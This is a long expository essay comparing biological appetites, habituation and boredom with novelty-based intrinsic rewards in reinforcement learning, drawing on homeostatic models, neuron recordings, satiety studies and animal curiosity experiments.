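# Satiation, habituation and boredom: how artificial novelty-seeking compares with biological appetites

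## What do satiation, habituation and boredom mean for an animal and for a learning machine?

Animals and some learning machines stop pursuing things that recently attracted them, but for different reasons. A hungry rat stops eating when it is full. A rat that has sniffed an unfamiliar object for several minutes wanders off, but it will still investigate a new one. A computer program that receives a numerical reward for reaching new situations gradually stops returning to old ones because they now yield very little reward.

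The differences show up after a break. By the next day, the first rat is hungry again and the second has regained some interest in the object it abandoned. The program's record of where it has been has not changed, so unless its designers built in some way of forgetting, the old situations will never again earn the full reward. Psychologists call the first rat's loss of hunger satiation and the second rat's loss of interest habituation. They use boredom for the state that drives a person or an animal to leave a dull activity. Machine-learning researchers have borrowed this vocabulary and describe programs as curious or bored, so it matters what the words originally meant.

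### Satiation

Satiation is the fall in a drive after its object is consumed. The drive returns after deprivation. Food is the usual example, but *The psychological basis of reductions in food desire during satiety* also lists drink, sex and narcotics. Physiologists often distinguish "satiation", which ends a meal, from "satiety", which delays the next one, as *Satiation and Stress-Induced Hypophagia* does. A comparison with machines can treat the two together, since both belong to one drive that switches off and stays off for a while.

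Satiation acts on behaviour faster than learning does. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes a 1971 experiment by Mollenauer in which rats learned to run down an alley for food. Rats trained and tested hungry ran faster than rats trained and tested fed. Rats trained hungry but tested fed slowed down immediately. They did not first have to eat the food and discover that it had become less rewarding, because some internal condition acted directly on the strength of the behaviour.

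The word "drive" is slightly imprecise even here, because it covers both wanting and liking. After a meal, people like the taste of food less, but their desire to eat it falls much more. A machine's reward is a single number that doesn't separate the two.

### Habituation

Habituation is a decline in response to one repeated stimulus. The response recovers with rest, and the decline does not extend to all other stimuli. *Habituation to pain* quotes the 2009 definition by Rankin and colleagues, which explicitly excludes declines caused by tired muscles or dulled sense organs.

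*Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) describes a clear case of habituation in rats that could poke their snouts into a hole to switch on a light for five seconds. The rats poked most in the first six minutes of a session and then less and less, but they began each new session poking more often than they had at the end of the last. Fullness cannot explain this pattern, because a light is not food. In a further test, the experimenters moved the light from the front of the chamber to the rear after half an hour, and poking rose above its usual level for that stage of the session. Fatigue cannot explain the rise, because a rat too tired to poke for one light would be too tired to poke for the other.

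Rats that got the light on every poke responded less than rats that got it about once every six minutes, whereas animals deprived of food or water generally work harder the more often they get it.

Real meals probably involve both satiation and habituation. People and animals who have slowed down on one food often speed up again when a different food appears, even though their stomachs haven't emptied. Lloyd and colleagues lean towards habituation as the main reason responding for food declines within a session, though they concede that satiation is hard to rule out for anything an animal swallows. The best way to tell the two apart is to change the object, which should revive a drive that fell through repetition but not one that fell because a need was met.

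### Boredom, fatigue and permanent learning

Boredom pushes an agent away from its present activity because that activity offers too little information or engagement. Seiler and Dan (2024), in *Boredom and curiosity*, compare it to hunger because it arises from a lack of information, feels unpleasant and sends the individual elsewhere. They compare curiosity to an appetite for a particular dish because it draws the individual towards a specific source. A habituated rat may ignore the light and sit still, while a bored one should look for something else.

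That "should" is hard to test in a rat. People can fill in questionnaires about how bored they feel, but for animals, experimenters measure how much stimulation they seek in monotonous surroundings. Seiler and Dan admit that curiosity could produce the same behaviour, so the evidence for boredom in animals is weaker than the evidence for satiation or habituation.

Fatigue and boredom are easy to confuse because both make people drop a task, but fatigue calls for rest, which boredom makes unpleasant. *Too hard, too easy, or just right?* (Embrey, Mason and Newell, 2024) notes that people usually avoid mental effort but also avoid boredom, which sets in when they cannot use their abilities. *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* (Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues, 2021) explains both fatigue and boredom through the value of whatever else the mind could be doing.

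Rest undoes satiation, habituation and fatigue, but not permanent learning. Someone who has learned the answer to a riddle does not need to ask again after a week off. The boundary between habituation and permanent learning is not sharp, though, because some of the decline in a habituated response can last for days or weeks. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* models the decline as two processes. One fades with time. The other depends on the animal associating the stimulus with the place where it encountered it, and persists as long as the place stays the same. A program that keeps a lifelong tally of the situations it has visited has something like the lasting process, but lacks the one that fades.

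### The parts of a reinforcement learner

Most of the artificial drives that can be compared with appetite come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program is called the *agent*. At each time step $t$ it observes the *state* $s_t$ of its surroundings, picks an *action* $a_t$, receives a number called the *reward* $r_t$, and enters a new state. Its *policy*, which *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to collect more reward over time.

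Usually later rewards count for less. With a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the agent tries to maximise

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Many tasks also come in *episodes*, attempts that end when the agent reaches a final state or runs out of time, after which it starts again. If the designer measures novelty only against the current episode, everything becomes new again at each restart.

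The reward can have two components, which *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) adds together at each step. The extrinsic reward comes from the environment, such as points for finishing a maze. The agent computes the *intrinsic reward* from its own experience, such as novelty or learning, and not from success at an assigned task. The learning procedure works the same way on both. Barto cautions against reading "intrinsic" as "inside the body", because an animal's nervous system produces every reward signal, including the one for food. Intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ in what they are calculated from.

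In the standard formulation, the reward depends on the state and the action, so the same action in the same state gives the same reward the thousandth time as the first. For the reward to fade, as it does in satiation, the designer has to base it partly on something that changes with experience, such as a simulated blood-sugar level or a count of past visits. Barto allows for this by dividing the state into external and internal parts.

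### Four tests for a drive

Four questions can be put to a biological appetite and an artificial reward alike.

1. **Does the drive fall with consumption?** Let the agent have more of the object, change nothing else, and see whether the next helping attracts it less.
2. **Does it return after deprivation?** Withhold the object for a while, then offer the same object again.
3. **Is its reward capped per step?** A reward is capped per step if it cannot exceed a fixed amount at any one moment.
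4. **Is it capped in total?** A reward is capped in total if its sum over the agent's whole life cannot exceed a fixed amount.

Hunger passes tests 1 and 2. A rat's response to the light also passes both if exposure is treated as consumption, so the change of object is still needed to distinguish satiation from habituation. Permanent learning passes test 1 but fails test 2.

A small calculation shows that Tests 3 and 4 are different questions, though they sound alike. Three agents each receive a reward of 1 at the first step. The first agent continues to receive 1 at every step. The second receives $1/\sqrt{n}$ at step $n$, so its reward shrinks slowly. The third agent's reward halves at each step.

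| Reward at successive steps | Most at any one step | Sum after 100 steps | Sum after 10,000 steps | Ceiling on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, … | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | none |
| 1, 1/√2, 1/√3, … | 1 | about 18.6 | about 198.5 | none |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | 1 | just under 2 | just under 2 | 2 |

All three rewards have the same cap per step, but only the halving reward has a capped total. In the middle row, the reward falls to 0.01 a step by step 10,000, so the drive looks exhausted, yet the total (roughly $2\sqrt{n}$) grows without limit if the agent keeps going. A fading reward has a capped total only if it fades fast enough. Conversely, if rewards are never negative, a cap on the total also caps each step.

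The difference can change what an agent does. Suppose each of the three could at any time finish a task worth 50 points, after which its run ends and it earns nothing more. Ignoring discounting, the agent with the constant reward earns more from its drive by putting the task off for 51 steps than it would by finishing at once. The agent with the slowly shrinking reward needs 662 steps to earn more than 50 points this way. The agent with the halving reward never does, because its drive yields less than 2 points in total however long it waits.

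Discounting complicates this because it makes sums finite that would otherwise grow forever. *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2022) mentions this as a benefit of discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the endless stream of 1s has a discounted value of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. This is not satiation, because at step 10,000 the agent still looks ahead to a future worth 100, as it did at the start, and has the same incentive to continue. Test 4 therefore concerns the undiscounted sum. Test 3 is much easier to pass than Test 4, and Barto's account of a well-posed problem already assumes a bounded reward function.

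### Reid and Hobbes on desires that do not fill up

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid drew a version of this contrast in *The Principles of Action*, one of his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788). He restricts the word "appetite" to desires that are accompanied by an uneasy sensation and are periodic, meaning that their objects sate them for a time and then they return. His examples are hunger, thirst and lust. He adds acquired appetites for tobacco, opiates and drink, which come and go in the same way.

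Reid contrasts these with what he calls simply "desires", chiefly for power, esteem and knowledge. Desires have no characteristic uneasy sensation, and they are constant because getting their objects does not sate them. Reid's appetites pass tests 1 and 2 of the four, but his desires fail test 1, so there is nothing to be restored under test 2. He makes no claim about caps, and a constant desire can still be quite mild.

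Reid also described something close to boredom. He thought weariness works much like an appetite for rest, but that people naturally find total inaction as uncomfortable as excessive labour. He considered a man with nothing to hope for, fear or do more miserable than a sailor in a storm.

Thomas Hobbes had written about curiosity more than a century earlier, in *Leviathan* (1651). He uses "appetite" and "desire" almost interchangeably, but chapter 6 contains much of the substance of Reid's distinction. Hobbes calls curiosity, the desire to know why and how, a "lust of the mind" whose delight in the continual production of knowledge "exceedeth the short vehemence of any carnal pleasure". He thought that only humans have it. Reid disagreed because he had watched a cat examine every corner of a new home.

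Hobbes writes in chapter 7 that a train of thought governed by the desire for knowledge ends when the thinker either finds the answer or gives up. The desire itself continues and moves to another question. That looks more like the rat with its second object than like a hunger that no meal can reduce. Hobbes's account leaves open what would happen to curiosity if there were no questions left.

Reid and Hobbes differ most over why such desires persist. Reid held that people want power, esteem and knowledge for their own sake. As evidence, he noted that people wish for fame after death, when it can bring them no pleasure. Hobbes had already answered this in chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, where he said that people enjoy the thought of that fame while they are alive. Reid's other argument is harder to dismiss. People give up ease and pleasure to get power or knowledge, and he thought it would be absurd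 to sacrifice an end to something wanted only as a means to it.

Hobbes reduced the desires for riches, knowledge and honour to the desire for power, and he attributed to everyone a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death. He thought people keep acquiring power because they cannot secure what they have without getting more. This could be true even if power did not become more enjoyable as it accumulated, and even if people would be content with a moderate amount. On this account, the desire has no natural stopping point while rivals remain, though a person whose position was perfectly safe might have no reason to seek more.

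## How do hunger and thirst switch themselves off?

Hunger and thirst have a natural stopping point, which Hobbes denied to the desire for power. The American psychologist Clark Hull explained this with his drive-reduction theory, which he set out in *Principles of Behavior* (1943) and which dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. Hull thought that bodily needs produce a drive, that animals repeat whatever reduces it, and that food is rewarding because it reduces hunger. In his theory, an animal stops eating once the need is gone because food is no longer rewarding.

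Keramati and Gutkin (2014) describe the main problems with Hull's theory in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Animals don't find food rewarding when it is injected straight into a vein, even though it reduces their need. People work for money, which reduces no bodily need. Animals also eat and drink before they are short of anything, which pushes them away from balance. Keramati and Gutkin kept Hull's central idea, turned it into an equation and combined it with reinforcement learning.

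### Reward as a fall in drive

Their model describes the body as a list of internal variables $h_1, h_2, \dots, h_N$, such as blood glucose and temperature. Each has a set point $h_i^*$, the value that the body works to keep. Hunger is then a homeostatic drive, meaning that its strength is the distance from a set point. For the whole list, the drive is

$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_{i} |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

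and the reward for an outcome that moves the body from state $H_t$ to state $H_{t+1}$ is the drive before minus the drive after:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

If energy is the only variable, with $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive is the square root of the deficit's fourth power, which is the deficit squared. An animal starts four units short and eats one-unit meals.

| Meal | Deficit before | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
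|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Second | 3 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Third | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fifth | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The five meals are identical, and only the animal's deficit changes. The fifth meal takes the animal one unit past its set point, so eating becomes a punishment. If the animal then fasts until it is four units short again, the next meal will again give a reward of 7. The model therefore passes the tests of consumption and deprivation.

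The exponents determine how the value falls. With $n = m = 1$, every meal up to the set point would give a reward of exactly 1, and a starving animal would be no keener to eat than a slightly hungry one. Making $n$ larger than $m$ gives the early meals their higher value and also makes the animal cautious. From four units short, a certain meal of two units gives a reward of 12, while a coin toss between four units and nothing gives 16 or 0, an average of 8.

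When $m$ is larger than 1, one need reduces the reward for meeting another. Suppose the animal is four units short of water as well as food. The drive starts at $\sqrt{256 + 256}$, or about 22.6, and the first meal lowers it to $\sqrt{81 + 256}$, or about 18.4. The reward for that meal is about 4.3, compared with 7 when the animal was short only of food. Keramati and Gutkin therefore require $n > m > 1$. They cite experiments consistent with this, which show that rats press a lever more times for one helping of food when they are hungrier, and that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

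A stricter test would use a very large meal. An animal one unit short that takes in four units at once ends up three units over, so its drive rises from 1 to 9 and the reward is −8. Earlier models multiplied the size of the meal by the deficit, which would make this meal four times as good as a one-unit snack. Keramati and Gutkin propose comparing the two meals in an experiment, which could tell the two kinds of model apart.

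### Why the model needs discounting

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point, provided that it discounts the future. The proof takes a few lines. Write out the discounted sum of rewards for a path that ends at the set point:

$$G = (D_0 - D_1) + \gamma (D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2 (D_2 - D_3) + \dots$$

Every drive after the first appears twice, once as the "after" of one step and once, slightly discounted, as the "before" of the next. Collecting the terms gives

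$$G = D_0 - (1 - \gamma)\,(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots)$$

The starting drive $D_0$ is fixed, so as long as $\gamma$ is below 1, the only way to increase $G$ is to reduce the bracketed term, which is the discounted total of the drive over time. The policy that maximizes $G$ therefore also minimizes this total.

With $\gamma = 1$, the bracket drops out and $G$ equals $D_0$ whatever the animal does in between. An animal four units short could eat four meals in a row, or first starve until it is five units short and then eat five. Without discounting, both plans give a total reward of 16, because the reward from the extra meal exactly cancels the penalty for the extra hunger. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the direct plan gives about 14.7 and the detour about 11.0.

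Keramati and Gutkin take this as a reason why animals discount future rewards. The argument is weaker than the proof, because the need for discounting comes from rewarding the animal for *changes* in drive. An animal punished at every step by its current level of drive would also prefer the direct plan, even without discounting, because the levels add up to 14 on the direct plan and 55 on the detour. So the explanation works only if brains calculate reward as a change in drive, which the proof cannot establish.

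### Thirst fades before the body absorbs the water

Animals stop drinking long before water has restored their blood, and so much sooner than the simplest reading of the equation predicts. Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, used optical fibres to record a fluorescent signal of nerve activity from neurons in the mouse subfornical organ, a small brain structure that monitors the concentration and volume of the blood. A night without water made these neurons very active. When the mice could drink again, the activity began to fall at the first lick and dropped sharply within a minute. The mice stopped drinking when it had returned to its baseline, yet blood samples taken five minutes after they were given water were still as concentrated as before.

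The neurons help cause thirst. When experimenters silenced them with light, dehydrated mice stopped drinking altogether. The mice began again about two minutes after the light went off.

The neurons did not respond when the mice licked an empty bottle or saw water. A piece of cold, dry metal in the mouth lowered their activity, which may be why sucking ice relieves thirst. Very salty water, which makes dehydration worse, at first lowered the activity as quickly as fresh water did, but after about a minute the activity rose again. Zimmerman and colleagues infer that the brain receives a fast signal that the animal is swallowing liquid and a slower one, possibly from the gullet or stomach, about how salty the liquid is.

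Hunger neurons respond even earlier. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, used the same recording method on AgRP neurons, cells at the base of the brain that drive eating. When mice that had fasted overnight received a pellet of ordinary food, the fluorescent signal from these neurons fell by 37 per cent, and 96 per cent of that fall came before the first bite. A rubber stopper of about the same size had little effect.

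AgRP neurons, which make a mouse eat, go quiet before it eats and stay quiet throughout the meal, so their silence can't be what ends it. The experiments in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* suggest that the neurons' earlier activity has a lasting effect. Stimulating them for as little as one minute, with no food present, made mice eat more afterwards. After 30 to 60 minutes of stimulation, the mice ate nearly as much as if they had fasted overnight. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* links the effect to neuropeptide Y, a chemical messenger that the neurons release.

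We therefore shouldn't expect the activity of one group of cells to match the quantity $D$. Thirst neurons come fairly close, since their activity falls as the animal drinks, but AgRP neurons seem to combine the body's energy deficit with information about whether food is available. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* reports, from recordings of individual cells, slow changes that probably follow energy balance and others that occur within minutes or seconds of food cues.

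Keramati and Gutkin account for early signals by separating the effect an animal expects food to have on its body from the effect it actually has. The animal estimates the effect from taste and smell and calculates its reward from that estimate, while its body changes according to the actual effect. An experiment published by McFarland in 1969 supports this distinction. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight to the stomach in the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked more slowly as their thirst faded. The second group never adopted the yellow key, even though it delivered the same amount of water. In a further test, with the water divided between mouth and stomach in various proportions, the animals stopped after the same total amount regardless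 of the proportions.

That last result seems to conflict with the finding that thirst neurons in mice responded to events in the mouth. Both results make sense if the mouth provides a provisional estimate and the gut corrects it, as the salty water result suggests. Keramati and Gutkin's proof holds only if the provisional estimates, which come from taste and smell, are accurate on average.

### Eating and drinking ahead of need

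Anticipation also works over longer periods. Animals eat and drink before they have a measurable deficit, and their bodies release insulin before a meal begins. Eating starts to make mice thirsty before it changes their blood, and Zimmerman and colleagues found that the thirst neurons become active at the start of a meal. Yang, Wang and Oka (2021) explain in *Predicting changes in osmolality* that eating and drinking also alter the release of vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys save water, before the blood's water level changes.

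Some of this anticipation is learned. In an experiment from 1980 that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. The drop in temperature was large on the first day and had disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves up in advance.

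Hull's theory can't explain why an animal would deliberately leave its set point, but the discounted version can. For example, suppose an animal at its set point will lose four units of energy at the next step and can eat as much as it likes the step after. If it waits, its drive rises from 0 to 16 and then returns to 0. If it eats two units now, it is first two units over and then two units short, so its drive never exceeds 4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total discounted reward is $-1.44$ for waiting and $-0.76$ for eating early, so eating early is better.

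*Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* notes, however, that animals with no energy deficit can start eating in situations they have learned to associate with hunger.

### A new food revives eating

The worked example treats a meal as so many units of energy, which implies that someone who has eaten their fill of sausages should not want cheese either. Rolls, Rolls and colleagues tested this on students in Oxford in *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man* (1981). In the first experiment, 32 students tasted eight foods, rated how pleasant each was on a scale from −2 to +2, and ate as much as they wanted of one of them for lunch. Two minutes after they finished, the rating of that food had fallen by 0.97 on average, compared with 0.27 for the others. The gap was still there after 20 minutes. Seven of the eight foods showed the effect. The exception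 was roast beef, which the students still liked after eating their fill.

A second experiment measured how much people ate. Another 24 students had a lunch of either sausages or cheese on crackers and then, unexpectedly, a second course. Those who got the same food again ate 1,394 kilojoules in the second course, while those who got the other food ate 2,937. The students whose liking for a food had dropped most in the first course tended to eat least of it in the second.

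Rolls and colleagues named the effect sensory-specific satiety. It appeared even between foods of similar composition, so a separate set point for each nutrient wouldn't explain it. Judged by what happens when the food is changed, much of what ends a single-food meal looks like habituation, consistent with Lloyd and colleagues' view. Ratings of the uneaten foods also fell in the first experiment, though by less, and this may reflect satiation itself, but liking for the uneaten foods didn't change in the second experiment.

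The effect of variety has held up, though its size is uncertain. Embling, Pink and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of food variety on intake of a meal*, pooled 30 studies and found that people ate more when a meal offered more variety. The average difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, which is small to medium. Results varied widely between studies for reasons the researchers could not identify, and many of the studies had a high risk of bias.

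### Salt and peanut butter

Salt provides the best evidence that the value of a food can change sign, as the fifth meal's did. Rodents normally avoid strong salt solutions, but after losing sodium they drink them avidly. Their dopamine response, which is involved in learning about rewards, changes too. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) discusses an experiment in which Cone and colleagues gave animals a signal followed by an infusion of salt. Animals that had learned about the signal while short of sodium showed a burst of dopamine, a chemical messenger, when they met it again in the same condition. Animals with the same training whose sodium was now in balance showed none. Like the rats in Mollenauer's alley, they didn't need to relearn what the reward was worth. The dopamine result shows only that the value disappears, and the evidence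 that it turns negative is that rodents normally avoid strong salt.

In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) fitted Keramati and Gutkin's model to the choices of sodium-depleted rats. When the rats could choose between sodium and potassium solutions, they took only about a tenth of their fluid from the potassium. The fitted model also reproduced the rise and fall of dopamine signals with need, a more impressive result than the fit itself. It reproduced the rats' willingness to drink lithium as readily as sodium too, but this is less surprising because Duriez and colleagues had assumed that the two taste the same to an inexperienced rat. The rats' behavior does show that a depleted rat chooses by taste and can mistake lithium for sodium.

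Very palatable food also affects the neurons that control appetite even when an animal isn't hungry. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary pellets had no effect on the hunger neurons of well-fed mice, while peanut butter lowered the neurons' activity by 24 per cent. *Leptin-activated hypothalamic BNC2 neurons acutely suppress food intake* reports that a different group of neurons, which suppress appetite, also responded to peanut butter in fed mice but barely responded to chow.

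Keramati and Gutkin model such food by adding a bonus $T$ to the reward of each helping, regardless of need. If $T = 2$ in the worked example, the reward for the fifth meal rises from −1 to 1, and the reward for the sixth is −1. The animal still stops, but one unit too late. In general, the bonus raises the stopping point by $T/2K$, where $K$ is the amount of nourishment in a helping. The model simulates overeating but does not show that the brain works this way. It makes the peculiar prediction that, for equally delicious foods, the overshoot will be larger when each helping contains less nourishment.

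### Electrical stimulation of the brain

If $K$ shrinks to zero while $T$ stays the same, $T/2K$ grows without limit and the animal should never stop. Laboratory experiments have come close to this case since the 1950s. *A new approach to assess gambling-like behavior in laboratory rats* describes how James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats kept returning to the part of a box where they had received an electrical pulse to certain brain regions. Rats would also press a lever or turn a wheel to get the pulse. It meets no bodily need, so nothing in the body changes to switch the behaviour off.

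According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, rats that can press a lever to stimulate the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres in the brain's reward circuit, may press for 24 hours or more until they collapse from exhaustion. They will cross an electrified grid to reach the lever. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* describes older studies in which rats chose stimulation over food even when this led to starvation. In that paper's own experiment, rats received continuous stimulation of the same tract for up to six weeks without having to do anything for it. They lost weight at first, stabilised within one to three weeks and then gained. The paper says this refutes the older belief that such stimulation overrides the need to eat. But its rats never had to choose between stimulation and food, so the experiment shows only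 that stimulation itself doesn't abolish hunger. The rats that starved in the older studies may well have been hungry and chosen stimulation anyway.

Electrodes excite every kind of cell near their tips, which makes the older electrode results hard to interpret. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) used light to activate only dopamine neurons, in mice that were neither hungry nor thirsty. Each lever press triggered five seconds of stimulation. To test for satiation, they gave eight mice two one-hour sessions with a break of about five minutes between them. The mice pressed as much in the second hour as in the first, whereas animals working for food slow down as they fill up.

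Other results from the same mice suggest that their craving had limits. When the number of presses required for each stimulation rose from one to three and then five, the mice pressed more and received the same number of stimulations as before, as if they were keeping to a preferred rate. When the requirement rose by five presses after every reward, they soon cut back. They stopped almost at once when the lever no longer worked. When they could prolong the stimulation by holding the lever down, their presses became shorter.

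Brain stimulation can keep an animal working for two hours with no sign of satiation, and perhaps for a day or more. A steady preferred rate is compatible with a cap on the reward per step, but it does not limit the total. No animal encounters brain stimulation outside a laboratory, so it is not an example of a natural reward that fails to satiate. The experiments are better evidence about the source of satiation, because they show that an animal's capacity to work for reward does not wear out by itself within a session. Hunger and thirst end because signals from the mouth, gut and blood make food and water less rewarding.

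### What a machine would have to copy

An artificial appetite therefore needs an internal quantity that consumption moves towards a set point, and a reward that depends on how far the quantity is from that point. A reward that simply gets smaller is not enough. The quantity also has to drift away from the set point again. Duriez and colleagues subtracted a little sodium from their simulated rats after every trial. Without such a loss, an agent would fill up once and never be hungry again, so it would fail the test of deprivation even though it passed the test of consumption.

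The reward should also turn negative past the set point. If it only shrinks towards zero, an agent with nothing better to do has no reason to stop, whereas an overfed animal has a reason to stop even in an empty cage. A machine that copied the early signals from mouth and eyes could stop before it had taken too much, but it would need a slower, more reliable measurement to detect when its intake had not met the need, as when an animal drinks salty water. The agent must also be able to earn reward only by changing the internal quantity, or it could trigger the reward directly, like the rat with the electrode.

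An appetite needs a regulated quantity, such as energy. Sensory-specific satiety is optional, since an agent could have a working appetite for energy without ever tiring of a particular food. For novelty, it is hard to say what the regulated quantity would be. Keramati and Gutkin restrict their theory to rewards that have a regulatory system, and they list novelty among the rewards they don't yet know how to include.

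## Did animal experiments show that curiosity is a drive like hunger?

In 1935 the psychologist Wayne Dennis put well-fed rats in a maze without food. They explored it anyway, and tended to choose paths they had not just taken. Under Hull's theory, a rat that has just eaten and drunk should have no reason to explore an empty maze. Glickman (1958), in *Reinforcing Properties of Arousal*, points out that the theory would first have to explain why such an animal runs at all, which seems to require an exploratory drive.

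Naturalists already knew that animals were curious. Around 1870, Charles Darwin left a live snake in a loosely closed paper bag in the monkey house of an English zoo. The monkeys dreaded snakes, but they came one after another to peep into the bag. The experimenters who later built mazes to study learning mostly saw curiosity as a nuisance, because it led their rats into blind alleys.

In the 1950s some psychologists responded to the problem by adding drives to Hull's list. Oudeyer and Kaplan's *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* credits Harry Harlow with proposing a drive to manipulate and K. C. Montgomery with proposing a drive to explore. Harlow and his colleague Robert Butler also proposed a drive for visual exploration. If these are drives like hunger, they should weaken when satisfied and strengthen with deprivation.

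### Monkeys that kept working

Harlow gave rhesus monkeys mechanical puzzles. The monkeys took them apart again and again, and often got better at it, although they received no food or other obvious reward. A stricter experiment tested whether monkeys would learn something new when the reward was handling an object. The experimenters fixed pairs of screw eyes, one red and one green, to a board. Only the red ones came out, and a monkey that grasped one could remove it and handle it for several seconds. Within a few sessions the monkeys were reaching for the red ones and mostly ignoring the green.

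Butler used a similar method for sight in 1953. He put each monkey in a dimly lit box with two small doors, one yellow and one blue, and left only the blue one unlocked. Pushing it open gave the monkey about 30 seconds to look at the laboratory outside, and the monkeys learned to choose blue. Monkeys alone in a soundproofed room also preferred a lever that played 12 seconds of noise from their colony to one that did nothing, and they switched when the experimenters moved the noise to the other lever.

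The monkeys are unlikely to have learned to value these things by associating them with food, because infant monkeys handle objects within days of birth. By two or three months, they will learn simple problems for a chance to handle something.

The behaviour was also very persistent. Monkeys manipulated devices throughout a ten-hour session. In an experiment Butler and Harlow published in 1954, most of the monkeys kept pushing the door for many hours without slowing down. Other monkeys held open a spring-loaded door for several hours a day, day after day, to watch a lively scene. In a later encyclopedia article, *Stimulation Drives*, Butler argues that this persistence matters because a fundamental drive should produce strong and lasting behaviour.

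But the monkeys' persistence also counts against the comparison with hunger, since a monkey working for food would have been full long before ten hours had passed. On the test of whether consumption reduces the drive, these monkeys seem more like the mice that worked for brain stimulation.

The view through the door may have held the animals' interest because it kept changing. Each look at a colony of monkeys shows something slightly different, much as a buffet offers a new dish whenever a diner tires of the last. The puzzles are harder to explain this way, because their parts stayed the same. The sound experiment is weaker evidence of persistence than it may seem, because its sessions were a week apart. Pressing did not decline over a long series of sessions, but any lost interest had plenty of time to return between them. Even ten hours of steady work cannot show whether a drive's lifetime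 total has a limit.

### Rats that tired of one thing

Rats lose interest much faster. When experimenters put a new object in a rat's cage, the rat touches and sniffs it, but within a few minutes it visits the object far less often. If they add another new object, the rat starts exploring again at once. After a rest, the rat regains some interest in the first object, though seldom all of it. Montgomery found in 1953 that the decline also spreads to similar objects. This is almost exactly the pattern that defines habituation.

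Monkeys habituate as well, but not to everything about a stimulus. Humphrey (1972), in *'Interest' and 'pleasure'*, found that two separate factors determined which pictures or coloured lights monkeys preferred. Their interest depended mainly on how much information a stimulus contained, and it faded quickly if the stimulus did not change, but the pleasure they took in qualities such as colour and brightness remained stable. A monkey may therefore keep looking at something after it has stopped being curious about it.

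Habituation can also make an animal turn away from a place where it has just found food. In 1918 Karl Lashley ran 49 rats in a simple maze with one dead end. On the first run, 25 of them took the correct turn and got food. On the next run, 17 of those 25 went the other way, although the food should have reinforced the first turn. If each rat had chosen at random, 17 or more would have switched about 5 per cent of the time, so this result is not strong evidence by itself, but later experiments confirmed it. When Wingfield and Dennis offered rats four routes to food in 1934, 43 per cent of them used all four. Only 9 per cent would have done so by chance, since the probability that four random choices among four routes all differ is $4!/4^4 = 24/256$.

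Psychologists call this behaviour spontaneous alternation. Hull's theory could explain it without curiosity, because it held that making a turn leaves the animal briefly reluctant to make the same turn again. This is hard to test in an ordinary T-shaped maze, where the rat walks up the stem and turns left or right, because a different turn always leads to a different arm. Montgomery and others therefore arranged mazes in which the same turn could lead somewhere new. The rats repeated the turn to reach a different place instead of alternating turns and returning to the same one, so they had tired of the place rather than the movement.

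In 1953 Murray Glanzer varied how long rats stayed in the maze arm they had chosen. The longer he kept them there, the more likely they were to choose the other arm next time. Waiting outside the maze between runs usually made them less likely to switch. Interest in an arm thus falls with exposure and returns after a break, much as hunger falls with eating and returns with deprivation. But the rats went straight to the other arm, which suggests that they had habituated to the first arm rather than satisfied a general appetite for novelty.

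Alternation alone cannot show whether rats approach what is new or avoid what is familiar. Butler thought that another maze experiment settled the question. Experimenters held rats in the stem of a T-maze, where they could see a white arm and a black arm through a glass door. They then took the rats out and replaced one arm, so that both arms were the same colour. The rats had just seen both colours, so avoiding a familiar colour gave them no reason to prefer either arm. Almost every rat entered the arm that had changed.

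The experiment clearly shows that rats notice and respond to change. It rules out avoidance of the familiar less clearly, because a rat may get used to a particular colour in a particular place. If the left arm was white before and still is, it is the more familiar of the two, so a rat that avoids the familiar would also choose the right arm.

### What happens after confinement

In the experiments most like studies of hunger, researchers first deprived animals of stimulation. In 1957 Butler kept monkeys in an empty, lit box for two, four or eight hours with no view out. He then unlocked a small door that opened onto the monkey colony. The longer a monkey had been shut in, the more often it opened the door.

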